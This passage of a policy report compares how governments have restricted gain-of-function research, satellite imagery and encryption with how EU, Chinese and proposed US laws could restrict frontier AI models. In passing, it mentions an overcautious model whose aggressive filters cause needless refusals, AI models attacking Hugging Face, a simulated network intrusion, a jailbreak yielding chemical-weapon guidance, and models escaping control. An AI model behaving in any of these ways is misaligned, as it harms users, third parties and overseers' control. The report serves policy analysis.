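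Giving the scientists a chance to respond changed the result. The split vote shows how much experts can disagree about the same evidence when they haven't agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House in October 2014 paused funding for "gain-of-function" research on flu, SARS and MERS. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause lasted more than three years and stopped about twenty projects, although NIH later exempted around half. Some of the affected scientists had been adapting MERS to infect mice so they could test treatments, and hardly anyone considered this work a pandemic threat.

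The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review for proposals that it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an especially dangerous enhanced pathogen. The department did not name the members of the review panel or publish their reasoning. In 2019 the public learned from a report in *Science* that the panel had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that outsiders could not check how the panel had weighed the risks. In 2023 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, criticised the department for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant, since some dangerous projects might never have reached the panel as a result.

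The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, and universities prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May, the day before. He gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The office missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the office had no practical reason to miss it.

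The replacement, dated 20 July, is the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy depends instead on the possible consequences of an experiment, and lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new species. Agencies may not fund a project that has "a substantial risk" of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If an experiment "could potentially" do so, a single review body must examine it first.

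A list lets scientists know in advance what is restricted, but they can make something dangerous that is not on it. A test based on consequences can cover such work, though scientists may struggle to tell whether it applies to their own. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 5% chance of producing a more contagious virus. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood", so one university might send the experiment for review, another might treat it as prohibited and a third might decide that neither rule applies. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal research money for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that some experts fear the restrictions will weaken preparations for outbreaks.

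The new review body will be less secretive than the old panel because it must report its recommendations publicly each year and confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest. It should finish a review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but the policy gives scientists no way to appeal a rejection. The deadline for creating the body is mid-October 2026, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add the policy to grants and contracts. The suspension that began in May 2025 continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

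The policy leaves two large gaps. It does not prohibit privately funded research, and it generally lets scientists design new pathogens on a computer, though the restrictions apply if they plan to make one. The White House science office is to set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

### Satellite images

A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite from the United States. Under the rules of 2006, departments agreed on many of the conditions in private and made them permanent. NOAA, which issued the licences at the time, explains in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) why this stopped working. In 2006 there were about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 more than 250 others had started operating or were planned. American companies could not sell radar images sharper than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres.

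In 2019 NOAA proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Commenters objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. NOAA then adopted an idea from several of them and sorted satellites by whether customers could already get comparable images:

| Tier | Who else supplies comparable images | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources without a US licence, such as foreign companies | Minimal |
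| 2 | Only US-licensed companies | Officials may also order temporary limits on taking or distributing images |
| 3 | Nobody | The limits in Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that satellite |

Restricting a Tier 1 satellite would achieve little, because customers could buy similar images abroad. When a foreign company starts offering images comparable to those from a higher-tier American satellite, the department can move that satellite to a lower tier without writing a new rule.

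The test depends on two definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Images are "available" if someone other than a government can get them readily and consistently, so images from a foreign spy satellite don't count. Two images are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other, based on factors such as sharpness and how often the satellite passes over.

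For Tier 3, the department must aim for the least restrictive conditions. It must consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would work, and whether it covers only images that nobody else supplies. It must also consider whether the government could protect itself another way, whether a milder condition would be enough, and whether the company could reduce the risk itself. Conditions last at most a year. The department can extend them twice, and after that only if the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks.

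The procedure is also fairly generous to companies. The Commerce Department must decide on an application within 60 days, half the time it had before, according to SpaceNews. A company can appeal against its tier or a condition, get a hearing and then go to court. But the Commerce Department must accept the Defense or State Department's findings on the six questions, so the department that wants a restriction also judges whether it is necessary. The rule also bars appeals to the extent that they involve military or foreign affairs, which could exclude many of the most important disputes.

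The time limits worked. In July 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA announced that it had removed 39 temporary conditions. It kept a few at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must justify them again each year. The average time to issue a licence had fallen from 48 days to 14.

The war with Iran exposed a weakness in the rule on satellite images, which is that officials can ask companies to withhold images instead of ordering them to. In April 2026 Planet Labs, a Californian company, told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the US government had asked all providers to do this. Vantor, a competitor, said the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own limits. Planet's email, quoted in Free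 Press Journal, described the request as voluntary. A binding order would have required a decision by the Secretary of Defense or State, and the rule exempts Tier 1 satellites from such orders. The request required neither a formal decision nor evidence about other sources of images.

That evidence might have changed the decision. Columbia Journalism Review reported that nobody had shown that Iranian forces used images from any American company. Iran had its own sources, and *Washington Post* journalists had used Iranian images to investigate damage to US bases. The government could answer that Iran would hide its suppliers, and that a recent, sharp image of a base could help Iran aim a missile even if it already had older ones. But officials have not publicly compared what American companies' images would add to what Iran already had.

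In July SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. By November the limits covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces were not officially stationed, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report. Researchers use such images to assess harm to civilians. The satellite companies rely heavily on government contracts, so they had a strong reason to agree to the limits, as OpenAI did when officials asked it to delay GPT-5.6 Sol.

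### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI models have more uses than most of these technologies, and the way a developer supplies a model determines how much control it keeps:

| Technology | Main uses | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier see how people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Protecting data | No, once people have copies | No |
| Hacking tools | Attacking or testing computers | Usually not | Sometimes |
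| Pathogen research | Understanding and treating disease | Not after publication | No |
| Satellite images | Farming, journalism, warfare and much else | Only images not yet sold | Rarely |
| AI model on the developer's servers | Almost any work with text or code | Yes, within hours | Largely |
| Open-weight AI model | The same | No | No |

The satellite test is the most useful of the four criteria for AI. If officials had applied it in June 2026, they would have put the flaw-finding that Amazon reported in Tier 1, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. They would probably have put Mythos 5's ability to build exploits in Tier 3. Sorting abilities rather than whole models is harder than sorting satellites, because a satellite's sharpness is measured in metres, while a model's ability to build exploits is an uncertain estimate from tests.

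The satellite rule's time limits would be too long for AI. A Tier 3 condition can last a year before officials must renew it, but the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on UK AISI's defended networks only six months after Mythos 5 came out. Officials might need to justify an AI condition again every three months. The 40-bit limit on encryption shows the risk of writing a fixed number into a rule and leaving it unchanged. Controlling hacking tools took eight years, and dozens of new AI models would come out in that time.

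An availability test is also unsuitable for accidental harm. Stopping an American company from selling a satellite image hardly matters if the customer can buy the same image from a French company. But an eleventh laboratory making a flu virus more contagious adds another chance of a leak, even if ten laboratories abroad already do the same work. Likewise, an AI model that might cause unintended harm adds risk even if similar models are already available. Officials should use the availability test for deliberate misuse, where attackers choose among tools, and set a fixed limit on the risk of accidents.

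The hacking-tools rule shows how difficult general-purpose products are to regulate. It covers software "specially designed" to create, deliver or control intrusion software. A general-purpose model probably falls outside that definition, even if it writes better exploits than a product built only for that purpose. Officials could instead base a rule on what a model can do, but then they would restrict a tool that millions of people use for unrelated work. They could narrow the restriction to one ability, as Anthropic did with its filter.

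The exclusions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks are also harder to apply to a model. A researcher who reports a flaw normally sends it to the company that made the product, so the purpose is fairly clear. When someone asks Fable 5 to "fix this code", Anthropic often cannot tell whether that person owns the code. Identity checks would help, because a bank's security team is more likely to be working on the bank's own software than an anonymous user is.

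Restrictions are easier to enforce on AI models that people use remotely than they were on encryption software, because the company running the models can switch them off. Anthropic switched off two models in an evening, whereas officials could not delete every copy of an encryption program once somebody had posted it online. Open-weight models are more like encryption programs, because users can keep their own copies.

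EFF also argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional free-speech concerns as the limits on encryption, though it accepts that the models raise new questions. The comparison with encryption is weaker than EFF suggests. Fletcher relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights to learn an idea. Anthropic was also selling a service in June, not publishing its code. A developer or its users might do better to argue that the model's answers are speech.

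If judges reject that argument too, developers cannot rely on the free-speech safeguards that Fletcher applied. Congress could still provide the same safeguards by passing a law that sets a short time limit, requires quick court review and makes the government prove its case.

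## Which AI laws and proposals meet the requirements

No law or bill meets every requirement, but the European Union's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, one of several bills before the US Congress, come closest. The EU and China have laws that let officials keep a general-purpose AI model off the market. The United States has no such law, so its officials rely on older powers, such as the export controls they used in June, and on the review in Executive Order 14409, which is formally voluntary.

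The table compares the two foreign laws with three American proposals: the FRONTIER Act, a separate draft bill by Anthropic, and the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026.

| Requirement | EU AI Act | China's filing rules | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested evidence | Usually, but perhaps not for a withdrawal | Yes, mostly about content | Only if officials have published test methods | Evaluators' findings, which a judge weighs | Mandatory tests |
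| Joint development | Yes, for the code of practice | Comments on a draft standard | Comments on draft rules | Little sign of it | Government or licensed testers |
| Public rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Congress passes it | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| Published criteria | For scope, not for withdrawal | Yes, with pass marks | 50 casualties or $1 billion | About the same | "Unacceptable risk" |
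| Reasons and appeal | Both | Weak | Both | A judge decides first | A "well-defined" process |
| Time to fix | Ten working days to reply, except in emergencies | Before launch only | Yes, except in emergencies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Least restriction | Yes, as a general principle of EU law | No | Allowed but not required | Unclear | Unclear |

California and New York are missing from the table because their laws do not let officials block a release.

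### The EU AI Act

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures, have a model withdrawn and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

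The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

A case against a model could begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 the panel can alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and it must give facts and reasons. The AI Office can then ask the developer for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code.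 Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives makers of other products. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an urgent case they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. If the Commission had told Anthropic on 12 June that it planned to withdraw Fable 5, the company could have argued its case until 26 June. If the Commission had declared an emergency, the model could have gone offline as fast as it did, but Anthropic would have received written grounds.

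The Act also lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the problem before officials demand anything. If the developer commits to fixing a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and then close the case. This is the closest the Act comes to a remediation period, but the AI Office does not have to start a dialogue, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a repair is good enough.

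The rules on evidence have a more serious gap. The Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat that condition for restriction or withdrawal, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission would need better evidence to demand a new filter than to have the model withdrawn. Judges would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, but nobody has tested this in court. The Act also sets no score above which a model must be withdrawn.

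A developer can challenge a withdrawal in the EU's courts in Luxembourg. Judges can suspend the measure while they consider the case, which usually takes more than a year. On complex technical questions, they tend to look for obvious errors and otherwise defer to the Commission. Such a review would have been enough to help Anthropic if officials had never compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, but not if they had compared the two and drawn a debatable conclusion.

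#### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best example of the joint development that the open letter asked for. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. About 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere took part, and they saw three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

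For the most advanced models, the code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must test their models in these areas, in many cases with outside evaluators, and must define levels of risk in advance. However, the code leaves the most contested decision, which level of risk is acceptable, to each company. Two companies could follow the code and still set different limits for the same danger, and the Commission would have no common limit to hold them to.

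#### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. His firm represents such developers in the EU, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. There is no public sign that it has formally evaluated, restricted or fined anyone under these powers.

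The EU may struggle to act quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. The EU also relies on others to report problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models from "a corporate blog post", according to Gao. The AI Office has since opened complaint channels for the public, companies that build on other companies' models, and whistleblowers. These channels could provide better evidence than a phone call from a chief executive, provided the unit has enough staff to handle the complaints.

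### China's filing rules

Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials usually test the model themselves before accepting the filing, so the filing requirement works much like a licence.

The test has published pass marks. Under a 2024 technical standard, since made a national standard, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, picked at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

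In some ways this rule is better than anything in American law. A developer can run the test itself and know roughly how its model will score. The sample is also large. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%, far narrower than ten attempts on a cyber range could give. The 5% limit on needless refusals also protects ordinary users. That limit might have been hard for Fable 5 to meet because of its aggressive filters.

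But the test does not measure whether a model can break into a network. Eight of its 31 risks concern political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. A model could pass and still complete a simulated attack on a company, as Kimi K3 did in July.

According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2025 covers models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It places AI tools for designing pathogens in the top two of its five risk levels. But the framework is only guidance, and it sets no pass marks like those for content.

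A developer also has little protection if officials reject its model. The 2023 rules set no deadline for a decision and create no appeal. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but not its reasons for rejecting others. Chinese companies can sue government agencies under general administrative law, but a company that needs the same regulator to approve its next model has good reason not to. American encryption exporters made much the same complaint in the 1990s. A rejected company can correct its model and try again, and because the model is not yet on the market, no users lose access to it. But officials can also ask questions that aren't in the company's question bank, so a company that scores 95% on the published test can't be sure of passing.

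### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is about disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but nobody can use the law to stop a release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

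New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned deploying unreasonably dangerous models, but amendments in March 2026 removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a frontier model.

These laws can still provide evidence for a restriction elsewhere. For example, a federal official who doubts a model's safeguards can compare the developer's published framework with what the developer did. The laws' weakness is that they define dangerous models by the amount of computing used in training. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers can also use a fraction of the computing to make a smaller model that inherits much of a larger one's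 ability, so two equally capable models may fall under different rules. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check and hard to manipulate to target a particular company, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can build exploits. The Center wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on what models can do and update it regularly.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It has the most detailed procedure of the American proposals. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two systems, one for routine oversight and one for emergencies.

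Routine oversight would depend on the size of the developer. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, would also have to hire an auditor licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced its models' catastrophic risk enough for the benefits to outweigh it. This test is close to the rule of weighing harm against cost, but it applies to the whole model.

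*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives a developer time to fix faults that an auditor finds. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer must then report to the under secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. It must also publish a redacted version of the assessment and explain the redactions. An auditor who thinks a disaster is close must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

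The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. The danger would have to be imminent and involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to come from help with a weapon, where that help is not publicly available elsewhere, from serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model's escape from human control. The weapons condition is a test of marginal risk, and officials would have struggled to meet it in June because other public models found the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon.

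A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. Each order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions, the conditions for ending them and any repair that would remove the risk. The developer could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

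Anthropic would have been much better off in June under these rules. The order would probably not have been shorter, since a provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July. But Lutnick would have had to explain his concern and what would resolve it. He could also have issued a narrower order, because the rules allow one to cover only particular users or uses, or to apply only while a certain safeguard is missing. For example, he could have ordered Anthropic to send all code-repair requests to a weaker model.

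The bill has weaknesses that Congress could easily fix. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if he "has published methods bearing on the finding". He can therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods, which rewards the practice the open letter complained about. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods. The Secretary needs only a preliminary basis to issue a provisional order, and he may issue one even if a simple repair is available. He must consult the under secretary but may ignore the advice. The bill does not require him to choose the mildest measure that would work.

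It is also doubtful that the bill would have prevented the June letter. The bill would make its emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick did not cite such a risk. He cited, among other things, the possible use of the models by a foreign military intelligence service, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a separate ground with its own law. To rule out that argument, Congress would have to specify how the bill relates to the export controls.

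In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. After the Hugging Face attack, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, had pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during tests. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

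### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic privately pitched lawmakers a draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. A model could be halted only for foreseeable and imminent harm that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, much as in the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other department or official could suspend one.

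This is the strongest protection for developers in any of these laws or proposals. It resembles the safeguards that Judge Fletcher applied to encryption licences in 1999. It would also have benefited Anthropic in June.

Critics thought the draft suited Anthropic too well. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He is right that it would be harder, since Lutnick needed only a letter. But any procedure that fixed the faults of June would make it harder, so the objection has to be that the draft goes too far. On some points it does. Politico lists the covered dangers as a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control. Chemical weapons are apparently not covered, although Barton-Cooper's jailbreak of xAI's model produced guidance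 on building one. Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day in ordinary lawsuits, so a law could require their approval and still allow for emergencies, provided it sets a deadline in hours.

The draft is weakest on evidence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but nobody would license them or set standards for their work. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That would also weaken the judge's role, because the department would have little to put before the court if evaluators never looked hard for a danger.

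Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides some state laws, which it said was "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a bill as a starting point was a bad sign because it showed how weak a compromise the company would accept.

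### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for much stronger powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the CEO's proposal that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". They would decide through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

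That phrase describes what Anthropic lacked in June, but Amodei does not define the process. He mentions no deadline for officials, no right to see the evidence and no time to fix a fault. "Unacceptable" is also much vaguer than 50 casualties, and the word "imminent" is gone. Licensed testers are an improvement on the October draft, but the FRONTIER Act gives more detail about what would happen after a bad test.

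The power to block training raises a problem that the other restrictions don't, because testers can't try to make a model build an exploit before the model exists. Officials would have to judge the danger from smaller models, the developer's plans, or checks partway through training, and this evidence would nearly always be weaker than the evidence available for a release. But a mistaken pause in training would do less harm, because it takes nothing away from customers. It would be reasonable to allow a pause on weaker evidence if it were short and officials had to renew it.

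Amodei's speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Officials would not have to prove that any particular model was dangerous. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Developers could presumably sell the model during the wait, so the restriction is narrow, and applying the same wait to everyone leaves less room for favouritism. But someone has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last. A developer whose model barely crossed that threshold would lose up to three months of research with it, so officials would have to set the threshold as carefully as any other.

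### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. In October, he had objected that Anthropic's draft bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, which would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

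He has a point about the threshold. If more than 200 models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, even more will have passed 10²⁵, and many of those will be far less dangerous than the most dangerous models. Start-ups would then have to pay for auditors, which Anthropic can afford more easily. The remedy is to raise the threshold or base it on what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by letting the under secretary raise its limits.

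The charge fits the speed limit much less well, because a company that wants to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a rule that makes the leader wait while others catch up. The charge also doesn't fit the idea of giving evaluators almost the same access as employees, which mainly burdens companies with secrets to protect. Anthropic could still gain if officials adopted its existing tests and habits and rivals had to change theirs. That is a reason to let other companies and outsiders comment on the details. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would require this, but Amodei has not yet addressed it.

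### Demands for binding standards

Some campaigners worry more about weak rules than about unfair ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for mandatory independent audits, standards that the government sets and can enforce, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which evaluates models and could gain work from mandatory audits.

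The letter's proposals would meet the requirement for independent evidence, and binding standards would give developers something firmer to prepare for than an official's remark to a reporter. But the letter doesn't mention reasons for decisions, appeals or time to fix a fault. The signatories call their demands a minimum, so they may well accept such rights. Leaving these rights out is still risky, because fair procedure matters more when a standard is strict. If a mistaken finding can take a model off the market, rather than just embarrass the company, the company needs a way to show that the testers were wrong.

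Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed stronger emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. A company that disobeyed an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The most useful part may be the technical requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts or uses as well as the whole model, which would give officials milder options from the start. The bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors want only the Commerce Department to restrict models over imminent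 catastrophic risks.

California may act before Congress does. In early December, state legislators introduced two more bills, AB 1 and SB 27. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors and strongly support the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would limit the share of computing power that the biggest developers may use for AI research and development. It would also impose a wait like Amodei's. For a set time after a new model was last changed, its developer could train, test and sell it, or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to every developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained a sufficiently large model. They would apply without any finding that a particular model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would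 override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but a cap on computing power might survive because it does not fall into any of those categories.

In October, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. Democrat Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models than the negotiators had planned. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Democrats will try to regulate AI but that the administration will veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with the Democrats.
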